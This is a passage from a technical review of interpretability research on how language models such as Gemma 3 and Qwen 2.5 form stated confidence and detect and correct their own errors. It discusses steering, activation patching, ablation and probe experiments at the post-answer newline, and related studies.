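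Gains elsewhere were smaller and sometimes involved little error detection. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11% to 13.5%. But it kept its right answer on only 2.5% of the questions, while it switched from right to wrong on 8.5% and from wrong to right on 11%. This looks more like guessing again than recognising errors. On the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, gaining right answers on 10.6% of questions and losing them on 9.3%. A change in accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can detect its errors.

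### Detecting, revising and correcting

To correct a wrong answer, a model has to judge that the answer is wrong, give a different one, and choose the right replacement. It can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

Gemma changed 528 (98%) of the wrong trivia answers it had rejected and 328 (27%) of the wrong answers it had endorsed. Its verdict strongly predicts revision, but this may be partly because the last prompt contains the verdict. A rejection in the prompt could lead the model to give another answer, whatever its internal evaluation.

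Only about a third of the changed answers were right, and this share was similar whether Gemma had rejected the first answer or endorsed it. Rejecting "burrow" as the name for a hare's nest leaves thousands of other possible names, while rejecting one label on MNLI leaves only two. When Gemma rejected a wrong MNLI label and changed it, the new label was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

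Knowledge matters as well. When Gemma changed an answer that GPT-4o had supplied, its replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time. Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly on its first attempt and only had to repeat that answer, so this isn't a better form of self-correction.

A model can also correct an error without reporting it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three older models about their wrong solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27% when asked to verify its work. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10% and corrected 29%. Li did not ask the models to judge their right solutions, so GPT-3.5's rate might be high because it tends to call any solution wrong. But Claude 3 Haiku corrected errors despite its low detection rate, presumably because solving a problem again can give the right result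 even if the model never noticed the mistake.

When Gemma changed a wrong answer, its stated confidence predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.524. The strength of its verdict, measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N, was similar, at 0.531. Qwen's figures were 0.528 and 0.506. In both models, these signals helped predict whether an answer would change, but barely predicted whether the change would be an improvement.

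## Where inside the model is stated confidence formed?

Gemma's stated confidence predicted which of its wrong trivia answers it would reject, but the log-probability of those answers did not. Stated confidence must therefore reflect something that log-probability does not. Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to find out when and where the model computes stated confidence.

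### Two hypotheses and a line break

Gemma 3 27B rated its confidence in response to a prompt containing, in order, the question, its earlier answer, a line break, instructions listing the ten confidence phrases, and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. That final colon is the reporting token, because the model's output there selects the phrase.

Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes confidence only at the reporting token, by combining information about the question and the answer. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it computes confidence as soon as the answer is complete, and later positions retrieve the result when the prompt asks for it. "Cached" means that the activations at one position stay available to later positions while the model processes the rest of the text. The model's parameters don't change, and nothing carries over to the next conversation.

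The activations at the post-answer newline (PANL) can be used to distinguish the two hypotheses because the newline comes before the request for a rating, so the request can't have influenced them. A line break also has little meaning of its own, whereas the activations at the last answer token have to represent part of the answer.

Layer order provides another test. At each layer, a position can read what earlier positions held after the previous layer, so if confidence moves from the newline to the reporting token, interventions should change the stated confidence at the newline in earlier layers and at the reporting token in later ones.

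The design is less informative about what happens while Gemma is writing an answer. Kumaran and colleagues point out that activations depend only on the text so far, so reading an answer should produce exactly the same newline activations as writing it. But this holds only if the text before the newline is identical, and the two prompts differed. The answer prompt began with the confidence instructions, while the rating prompt began by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer. Strictly, then, the experiments show what Gemma computes when it reads its own answer, before it reaches the request for a rating.

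### Steering the rating

Kumaran and colleagues first tested whether steering could change Gemma's confidence rating. Their steering direction was the average difference in activations between 25 questions that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance". Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the direction could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled the direction to 3% of the usual size of the activations, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added it at one position and one layer at a time while Gemma rated 200 other answers.

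Steering at the newline raised or lowered the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the reporting token had its strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token directly after the newline or at an earlier colon within the instructions. The just-in-time hypothesis predicts an effect only at the reporting token, so this result favours cached retrieval.

Steering also worked at the last answer token, but not at the first answer token. Kumaran and colleagues left the last one out of their later experiments because its activations mix the content of the answer with any assessment of it. That was sensible, but it means the experiments don't show that confidence first forms at the newline.

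A strong push might change the rating merely by disrupting the model. The researchers checked this using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The newline activations for different questions usually had a similarity of at least 0.998. After the stronger push, similarity to the original activations fell to between 0.992 and 0.994, which is below the natural range, although the paper describes it as within it. However, the weaker push stayed within the range and still changed the ratings, while the stronger push shifted the activations at the token after the newline just as far without affecting the ratings. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation.

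### Restoring and removing the newline's activations

In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took 200 answers that Gemma had rated with high confidence and replaced the activations at the answer tokens with averages from other trials. The ratings fell to the lowest confidence phrase. Restoring the original activations at the newline in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, which would raise a rating that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 back to about 0.27. Restoring the token after the newline recovered nothing (−1.4%).

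Restoring the reporting token after layer 30 recovered almost everything, as expected, because the model converts the final activations there directly into its output. The recovery at the newline is more informative, but it is small. Kumaran and colleagues attribute its small size to the method, which restored one position at one layer while the damaged answer continued to affect all the others. They may well be right, but if so, the experiment can't show how much of the confidence information normally passes through the newline.

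The researchers used mean ablation to test whether the model needs the newline. On 400 trials, they replaced the newline's activations with an average over 100 other trials, half with high confidence and half with low. This only partly disrupted the ratings, with the largest effect again at layer 25. Ablating the reporting token disrupted them from about layer 30 onwards, and ablating the token after the newline had no effect. Gemma therefore uses the newline, but must also have other sources or copies of the information.

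### Swapping activations between questions

Patching may also restore the identity of the answer, so Kumaran and colleagues used swaps to separate confidence from content. They replaced the newline activations in one trial with those from another, the donor, while keeping the question and answer in the prompt the same. If the newline held only content, activations from any other question should disrupt the rating about equally, whatever the donor's confidence.

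The experiment used 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence recipient trials, and gave each group donors of both kinds. Only 221 low-confidence trials were available, so some appeared more than once. Donors and recipients were matched for question and answer length. Low-confidence donors lowered high ratings and high-confidence donors raised low ones, and these changes were larger than those caused by donors from the recipient's own confidence group. The effect peaked at layer 26. Swaps at the token after the newline had no such effect, and swaps at the reporting token had it only in later layers.

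This is good evidence that the newline holds information that sets the level of the rating, but that information may not yet be an estimate of confidence. The newline could hold a summary of the question and answer, which the model uses to compute a rating at the reporting token when asked. Importing the summary of a doubtful answer would then lower the rating too. The steering result is evidence against this explanation, because the steering direction was averaged over 50 different questions, whose individual details should mostly cancel out. But a general property, such as how familiar the topic is, would survive the averaging, and the model could still convert that property into a rating only when asked.

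### Blocking the paths between positions

Kumaran and colleagues also traced the route by blocking attention, which stops information from passing directly from one position to another. The next table shows how often this changed the rating with the full prompt.

| Blocked path | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Reporting token reads the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Reporting token reads the question and answer | about 10% |
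| All later tokens read the newline | 20% |
| All later tokens read the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the newline can still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens read any part of the answer | 70% |
| The same, but the newline can still read it | 40% |

The reporting token evidently doesn't need to read the question or answer directly, since blocking this had no more effect than the control. Letting only the newline read the answer prevented many of the changes, so the newline matters. But 40% of the ratings still changed, far more than in the control, so tokens within the instructions probably read the answer directly too. Kumaran and colleagues define the just-in-time hypothesis as computation at the reporting token. Their results count strongly against that version, but the model may still do some of the computation at the instruction tokens, once the request for a rating has begun.

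Blocking the reporting token from attending to the newline had no effect with this prompt, but more than a hundred tokens lie between the two, and any of them could carry the information. Kumaran and colleagues therefore wrote a much shorter prompt, with confidence reported as a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention in windows of 12 layers on 500 trials. Blocking the same path now changed up to 21% of the ratings, peaking in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, peaking in layers 22 to 28. Blocking the reporting token from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than the control.

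The layers are consistent with information moving from the answer to the newline, and then from the newline to the reporting token. But most ratings did not change under each block. Some may have stayed the same because the reported digit changes only if another digit becomes more likely, and information may also have passed through layers outside the blocked window. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant route, but allow that overlapping circuits may contribute. The blocking results are stronger evidence that this route exists than that it is dominant.

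### How much of the rating does log-probability explain?

All of this could fit a first-order account if the newline merely stored the log-probability of the answer. To test that, Kumaran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings they could predict from six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, and how much from activations. They used 3,000 trials and tested each prediction on trials left out of the fit. The score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average rating.

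| Predictor of the rating | R² |
|---|---|
| Lowest log-probability of any token | 0.101 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.084 |
| Log-probability of the first token | 0.070 |
| Variance of the log-probabilities | 0.051 |
| Log-probability of the last token | 0.039 |
| Highest log-probability of any token | 0.025 |
| All six together | 0.100 |

They then added the newline activations to the six summaries and calculated the improvement:

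unique R² = R²(summaries and activations) − R²(summaries alone)

The activations added the most in layer 40, where they explained 38% of the variation in ratings beyond the 10% that the log-probabilities explained. Together, the two explained about 48%.

The true figure could be higher. In a separate analysis, a probe on the newline activations alone reached an R² of about 0.75. The difference may arise because the first analysis used a fixed setting to limit overfitting, while the second tuned that setting. Overfitting is a serious risk with 5,376 activations and 3,000 trials. If the 0.75 is accurate, the activations must explain at least 0.65 of the variance beyond what the six summaries explain.

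The ratings also depended on the prompt. Gemma gave one rating when it first answered, with the confidence instructions at the start of the prompt, and another in the main experiment, with the instructions at the end. The two correlated at 0.63, so each explains only about 40% of the variation in the other. Mean log-probability explained 4.9% of the variation in the first rating and 8.4% in the second.

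This analysis shows that stated confidence is not a simple readout of the answer's log-probability. As with Gemma's verdicts, it doesn't rule out every first-order signal, because none of the six summaries includes the probabilities of competing answers. It also doesn't show that the additional information is about correctness, since the ratings again separated right answers from wrong ones no better than mean log-probability did.

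### The token before the answer

Kumaran and colleagues also tested the colon directly before the answer, where the model computes the logits for the answer's first token. If stated confidence came from the signal that selected the answer, interventions there should change the rating. Steering, patching and mean ablation had no effect. A probe at that position predicted the ratings with an R² of only about 0.2. They conclude that the model has some evidence about its confidence when it answers but does not mainly use that evidence for the rating, which is what a second-order account would predict.

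The result may depend on the type of question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), whose first author is also Kumaran, used multiple-choice questions. Activations at the last token before the answer explained up to 39% of the variation in stated confidence, including 27 percentage points beyond what calibrated confidence explained. This doesn't directly contradict the null results, which concern whether the model uses the information, because a probe shows only that the information is present. But the activations clearly carried more information about stated confidence than in the trivia experiment. A multiple-choice question lists every option, so the model can evaluate its choice before it produces the letter, whereas an open trivia question gives it no answer to evaluate in advance.

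### Other tasks and a reasoning model

The newline had the same role in Gemma when Kumaran and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. It also had that role when they used BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, or MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Gemma answered 40% of the BigMath problems and 77% of the MMLU questions correctly. On MMLU, the swaps worked mainly by raising low ratings, and part of the effect was a trend that did not reach significance. Qwen 2.5 7B gave comparable results, although steering affected it less than it affected Gemma. The group later found that the newline also matters in error detection.

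Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers, fits the account less well. It wrote out its reasoning before answering trivia questions, and the prompt for the rating included that reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the question, the reasoning and the answer. Restoring the newline then brought back much of the confidence, while restoring the next token did nothing. Swaps at the newline also moved the ratings, again mostly upwards, perhaps because Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little room to raise the high ratings.

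Mean ablation of the newline, however, had no more effect on Magistral than ablation of the next token. This may be because the information could also reach the reporting token from the reasoning. Probes showed that information about the rating built up during the reasoning, and by the last reasoning token it was about as easy to read as at the newline. In Magistral, the newline therefore holds enough information to influence the rating, but the model can produce the rating without it.

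### What the reporting token adds

The model still has to turn the information at the newline into a phrase or number, and that step can introduce its own bias. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Wired for Overconfidence*, using two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, which rated their answers from 0 to 99. They measured how far the logits for six high ratings exceeded those for six low ratings, and traced which connections in the network widened the gap.

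A small set of components in the middle and later layers produced most of this effect at the reporting token. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap. Largely the same components were responsible across three sets of questions, and they responded to the answer largely regardless of whether it was right. Steering ten of them away from high confidence reduced the expected calibration error on one set from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. But lowering nearly all the ratings can reduce the error this way, so the result doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

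These findings are compatible with cached retrieval. Zhao and colleagues tested the components only at the reporting token, so they did not examine whether the newline supplied information about the particular answer. They also traced the components on selected cases, in which the model was confident in a wrong answer and became less confident when they substituted the right one. Such cases are likely to reveal a push towards high ratings that has little to do with whether the answer is correct. The model could still store information about each answer and then add a general upward bias when it reports its confidence.

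### Is this introspection?

If the model stores information that later determines its rating, the rating depends on an internal state that existed before anyone asked for a rating. This is a reasonable minimum requirement for introspection, and a rating formed only at the reporting token would not meet it. But the model forms the state by processing a question and an answer, and another model could form a similar state from the same text. The experiments therefore don't show that the model has access to anything about itself that an outside reader would lack. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection in any stronger sense.

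The state may also represent something other than the probability of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models then saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, although the prompt had not yet mentioned the choice. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Probes at the end of the question reached 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the answer.

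Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. In the four models that did not reason first, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer options could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

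In its variance analysis of Gemma 3, the earlier paper interprets the information beyond log-probability as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But in these multiple-choice tasks, the part of stated confidence that log-probability doesn't explain barely predicts whether the answer is right. Trivia questions may differ, because they don't give the model a list of options whose probabilities could already capture most of the useful evidence.

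Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of the option probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model respond "I don't know" more often. He took the direction from the activations just after the answer but applied it at the end of the later prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the decision to respond "I don't know" is sensitive to this direction, but not that the earlier state had already determined that decision. He concludes that stated confidence is a partial report of the model's readiness to commit to its answer. He warns that a self-report may track something different from what its wording suggests.

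## Does the same internal signal detect errors and show which can be corrected?

Interventions at the post-answer newline change Gemma's stated confidence, and that confidence predicts which of its wrong answers Gemma rejects. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues therefore searched the same position for information about Gemma's verdict on an answer and its ability to correct a wrong one.

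### Predicting the verdict from the newline

They trained linear probes on activations from the verification prompt, fitting each probe on four fifths of the trivia questions and using it to predict the outcome for the rest. The next table compares the probes at the newline in layer 30 with the best prediction from Gemma's observable behaviour. That baseline combines log-probability and stated confidence, plus the correctness of the first answer or the strength of the verdict where applicable.

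| Outcome to predict | Answers | Behavioural baseline (AUROC) | Newline probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The probe's advantage in predicting the verdict is largest among wrong answers. The activations at the newline, which come before the instruction to verify, distinguish the errors Gemma will reject from those it will accept far better than its stated confidence does.

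This is partly to be expected. The instruction is the same for every question and greedy decoding involves no chance, so the verdict depends entirely on the question and the answer. Some of the activations at those positions must therefore contain what is needed to produce it. The probe also shows that, by the middle of the network, the verdict can be read from a single token with a simple weighted sum of its activations. Probes did about as well at the end of the prompt as at the newline, and in Qwen 2.5 7B they also did about as well at the last answer token.

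Among the wrong answers that Gemma had endorsed, the newline probe predicted which ones Gemma would change (AUROC 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the behavioural baseline). The newline therefore contains information about Gemma's later behaviour that the Y or N does not convey.

### Does the probe predict the verdict or the truth?

The probe's score correlates at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict but at only 0.46 with the correctness of its answer. We can calculate from the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections that the verdicts themselves correlate with correctness at about 0.45. The probe's score therefore seems to predict correctness about as well as the verdict does.

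Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline contains more information about Gemma's accuracy than Gemma's stated confidence does. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because it measures how well each predicts the verdict. Testing the claim directly would require a probe trained on the correctness of the first answer.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had trained probes of that kind on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models wrote freely, so the researchers had to locate the answer within each response, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions answered by Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe on the last token of the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for a probe at the end of the question, 0.75 for the best measure based on logits, and 0.74 for the probability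 of "True". A probe on the token just after the answer did about as well as one on the last answer token, which is consistent with the later focus on the newline. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe had only a small advantage over logits on trivia (0.83 compared with 0.79).

Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. This is a useful test because a probe that measured only the question's difficulty would give all 30 about the same score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer improved accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. The gains were largest on questions where the model had no general preference for the right answer. Activations at the answer can therefore contain information about that particular answer, some of which the model doesn't use when it generates.

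*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) instead argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If so, a wrong answer that came from a strong but false association could produce internal states much like those of a right answer.

Probes may also pick up information that any capable reader could get from the text. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this with word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer, which predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.564. But these features are a weak substitute for a capable reader. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, and compared probes with another model trained to read the visible text. That model predicted correctness across questions about as well as the probes did. A similar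 model trained to read Gemma's questions and answers might come much closer to the newline probe's performance than word frequencies and lengths do.

### Which errors can Gemma correct?

Gemma changed 856 answers, about a third of them to the right answer. Kumaran and colleagues trained a separate probe at the newline to predict which changed answers were right, and it had an AUROC of 0.614. The behavioural baseline scored 0.475, but this exaggerates the probe's advantage, because a score below 0.5 mostly reflects noise from combining uninformative measures. The best single measure, the strength of the verdict, scored 0.531.

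With a sample of this size, the 95% interval around 0.614 is roughly 0.57 to 0.65 by a standard approximation. The probe is probably better than guessing, but not by much. If its scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, about 40% of the changed answers in the higher-scoring half would be right, compared with about 26% in the lower-scoring half.

Word frequencies and lengths predicted the correctness of the second answer with an AUROC of 0.585. The paper does not state which answers this figure covers. If it covers the same 856, these features predict correctness almost as well as the probe, but if it covers all questions, the two figures aren't comparable.

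In Qwen, the corresponding probe scored 0.679 on the 741 wrong answers that the model changed, compared with 0.575 for the behavioural baseline. When the analysis also included wrong answers that Qwen kept, the probe scored 0.774, but the paper gives the baseline as 0.568 in one place and 0.719 in another. The probe's advantage is therefore either 0.206 or 0.055, depending on which baseline is correct.

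These results suggest that detection and correctability don't share a single signal. The verdict probe's score is nearly interchangeable with the strength of Gemma's verdict, which hardly predicts whether a correction will succeed. Only a different weighting of the same 5,376 activations predicts success, and it does so weakly. The newline thus seems to hold both kinds of information.

### Could the probe be detecting what Gemma already knew?

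Correctability was much easier to predict for the wrong answers that GPT-4o had written.

| Wrong answer shown | Changed answers | Strength of verdict (AUROC) | Newline probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 856 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Plausible | 1,444 | 0.656 | 0.859 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 1,791 | 0.697 | 0.822 |
| Unrelated | 1,915 | 0.711 | 0.813 |

Kumaran and colleagues describe the behavioural measures as at or near chance here too. That description fits stated confidence (0.51 to 0.52) but not the strength of the verdict. They suggest that the probe does better with supplied answers because there are more changed answers and they are more varied.

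A simpler possibility is that the probe distinguishes questions Gemma could already answer from those it could not, since Gemma usually corrected a supplied answer by repeating its own earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues left the correctness of the first answer out of the baseline because the first answer in this experiment is the supplied one, which is always wrong. They could have included the correctness of Gemma's own earlier answer instead.

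The results with unrelated answers make this possibility more likely. If the prompt presents "violin" as the name for a hare's nest, comparing it with the question shows that it is wrong, but not whether Gemma can produce the correct answer, "form". The probe still scored 0.813, so most of its information probably came from the question.

A model's activations contain information about whether its answer will be right before it starts answering. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations after the question but before the answer, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A probe trained on trivia predicted whether the model would answer correctly, including on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the model's stated confidence.

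Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, come closer to measuring correctability. They put 4,000 factual questions to three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and collected one greedy answer and five samples per question. They looked for wrong greedy answers where at least one sample was right. In two of the three models, a probe at the end of the prompt separated these from other errors better than the entropy of the first answer token did. There were only 33 to 71 such errors per model, so the estimates are imprecise. The probe used activations from before the model answered, so it can't have been evaluating an answer. They state that their labels show whether a right answer is reachable, not whether the model recognises its own error.

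Kumaran and colleagues used the third token of the question as a control, but the model has read at most the first few words by then, so this control doesn't address the problem. The last token of the question would be a better comparison. If a probe there predicted corrections as well as one at the newline, the evaluation of the answer would have added nothing to the prediction.

They did control for P(IK), the share of right answers among 20 samples, and found that adding the newline still improved the prediction of whether the second answer would be right, raising the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934. But that analysis almost certainly covers all the questions, because the behavioural baseline was no better than chance on the 856 changed errors. Most second answers in the full set are right because the first was right and Gemma kept it. The control therefore doesn't show that the newline adds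 to P(IK) in predicting successful corrections.

Even on the right questions, P(IK) would be an imperfect control. A correct answer with a 5% probability has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 samples. P(IK) is also measured with the prompt that forbids reasoning, while the trivia prompt for the second answer allows it. Gemma might be able to reach some answers only by reasoning, and P(IK) would count those questions as unknown.

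### What near-zero cosine similarity means

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that error detection is independent of knowledge, because the weights of the verdict probe and the P(IK) probe have a cosine similarity of 0.007. Two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions would have about the same similarity.

Perpendicular weights can still produce similar scores, however. Suppose that one probe uses only the first activation in the list and another uses only the second. Their cosine similarity is zero, but if the two activations have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, so do the probes' scores. The correlation between two probes' scores is

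w_A · Σw_B / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

where w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this measure on probes that distinguish true from false statements in Llama 3.3 70B. It predicted how well a probe trained on one type of statement would work on another almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), whereas ordinary cosine similarity did much worse (0.56).

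The comparison also uses the wrong pair of probes for judging correctability. The figure of 0.007 concerns the verdict probe, but we would need to know how the correction probe's scores relate to P(IK) to tell whether that probe detects Gemma's prior knowledge.

### Restoring the newline

To test whether the newline can affect the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching on 1,000 trials. Corrupting the answer tokens reduced Gemma's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. On average, the log-probability of Y was 14.2 higher than that of N before the corruption and 4.15 lower afterward.

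The next table shows how much of the loss they recovered by restoring a single position.

| Position restored | Best layer | d′ after restoring | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15 | 1.23 | about 100% |
| Newline | 30 | 0.89 | about 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | about 107% |
| Token after the newline | any | no improvement | 0% |

The figure for the newline is (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09), or about 74%. This is far higher than in the earlier study of confidence ratings, where restoring the newline recovered 24% of the lost confidence, although the two studies used different measures. The order of the layers is consistent with information passing from the answer to the newline and then to the end of the prompt.

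Restoring the token after the newline had no effect on the verdict, although a probe there could predict it. The direction that the newline probe found may also have no effect on the verdict. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detected true answers was a poor one for steering. They compared it with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. When both had the same side effect on unrelated text, the detection direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much.

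In their work on stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline activations between questions to separate confidence from the content of the answer. They did not repeat that experiment for verdicts. The evidence that the newline supplies an evaluation of the answer, and not only the information needed to make one, is therefore weaker for error detection than for confidence ratings.

### Removing the newline and the answer token

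Replacing the newline's activations with an average had almost no effect on error detection, with d′ staying within 0.062 of its normal value of 1.20 at every layer. The gap between the log-probabilities of Y and N hardly changed either, so the null result doesn't arise because a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse to show an effect. The newline's activations are enough to restore most of Gemma's error detection, but they aren't necessary for it.

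Redundancy could explain both findings. If the newline and the last answer token each hold a copy of the same information, and later tokens can use either copy, removing one should do little harm and removing both should do a lot.

The results fit this prediction in only a few layers. In layer 22, ablating the last answer token alone reduced d′ to −0.21, so the newline evidently could not yet replace it. By layer 30, ablating the answer token did no harm, which suggests that other positions already had the relevant information from it. Between these layers, ablating both positions did more damage than ablating the answer token alone. In layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with the answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. If the separate effects added up, ablating both would have left a d′ of about 0.76. The extra loss suggests that the newline compensated for the answer token when only the answer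 token was ablated.

This result doesn't show what information the newline was supplying. Ablating the last answer token removes both the answer and any evaluation of it, and a copy of either at the newline could reduce the damage. Although the newline isn't part of the answer, its activations can draw on the answer, so they may also contain both.

The ablation and patching results for Qwen are similar, except that corrupting the answer reduced its d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, so it kept more than half of its sensitivity without access to the answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the question indicates how likely an error is. Qwen could detect some errors by rejecting more answers to hard questions, without evaluating those answers, so much of its apparent error detection may not depend on the answer.

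### Do the probes work on another task?

Newline probes also worked when Kumaran and colleagues trained them on MNLI, the task of labelling the relation between two statements. The next table shows how well probes trained on one task worked on the other. "Correction" means predicting whether a wrong answer becomes right when it is changed.

| Outcome | Trivia probe on trivia | MNLI probe on trivia | MNLI probe on MNLI | Trivia probe on MNLI | Cosine similarity |
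|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.986 | 0.934 | 0.868 | 0.587 | 0.132 |
| Verdict, wrong answers | 0.958 | 0.897 | 0.813 | 0.573 | 0.143 |
| Correction | 0.621 | 0.477 | 0.862 | 0.547 | 0.027 |

The MNLI probe predicted trivia verdicts well, even though the two probes' weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.132. The trivia probe did only slightly better than chance on MNLI. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe relied on a general feature of evaluation, while the trivia probe relied on features specific to trivia. The correction probes did not transfer in either direction, which the researchers attribute to the tasks requiring different knowledge.

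The high AUROC for correction on MNLI calls for some caution because the task has only three labels. If Gemma corrected some confusions between labels more reliably than others, a probe could do well by detecting which labels were involved. The behavioural baseline of 0.512 did not include the labels, so it does not rule this out.

Orgad and colleagues found similarly limited transfer across ten datasets. Their probes for correctness often remained above chance on a new dataset but rarely did better than the logits alone. The exceptions were mostly tasks that required similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models represent truthfulness in several separate, skill-specific ways.

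Later work is divided on whether poor transfer supports that conclusion. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports nearly perpendicular directions for correctness on different tasks and presents this as the reason probes fail to transfer. Ying and colleagues argue that such probes can miss a shared direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were barely better than chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, but a probe trained on all types of statement performed well on every type. Kumaran and colleagues trained each probe on one task, so their results don't rule out a general signal that joint training would reveal.

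The choice of layer can matter too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), early-layer probes trained on simple factual statements classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, but middle-layer probes generalised well. Kumaran and colleagues report transfer only for layer 30. Probes often lose some performance even when moved between similar tasks. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), they lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC when transferred across two sets of questions about financial filings.

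### A separate check that lacks the answer

Research on arithmetic shows that a model can check an answer with a different mechanism from the one that produces it and still miss the error. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge whether solutions to short worked problems were valid. In some solutions, the final answer didn't match the calculated result, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Others repeated the same wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

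Qwen 2.5 1.5B judged about 60% of the problems with a mismatch correctly, and a version trained for mathematics judged about 99% correctly. When the wrong number was used consistently, the ordinary version's accuracy fell to 12%, and the other models also did very poorly. Yet every model could give the right sum when asked to complete the equation.

The researchers traced this to attention heads, the units within each attention layer that select which earlier tokens to read. Some heads responded when the digits of the two numbers matched. Replacing the activations of six of these "consistency heads" with activations from a prompt containing a mismatch made Qwen much better at rejecting consistent errors. Its checks therefore depended much more on whether the numbers matched than on whether the sum was correct.

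The model may miss consistent errors because it checks the answer before it has computed the correct sum. The check took place mainly in the middle layers, while a probe could read the correct sum only in later ones. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from layer 22 to layer 1, Qwen's accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81%, presumably in percentage points.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, also found that a model can contain evidence of an error and still make it. In three-digit addition, their probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct one, even when the model was wrong, and predicted errors with over 90% accuracy. The probes also worked on written chains of reasoning that involved only addition. Prompting a model again at the steps the probes flagged improved its accuracy.

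Being separate from the calculation doesn't help the consistency check, because the check provides poor evidence about the sum. Gemma can't have used the same check for trivia, because the prompt contains no second answer to compare. But the arithmetic results make it risky to assume that an evaluation draws on everything the model knows, which is what Kumaran and colleagues propose happens at the newline.

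### How far do the results extend to larger models?

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B come from different companies and differ in size and depth, yet both show a verdict that is readable at the newline, recovery when the newline is restored, and overlap with the last answer token. These findings are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model. The evidence for correctability is weaker because the effect in Gemma is small and there is no control for prior knowledge on the relevant errors in either model.

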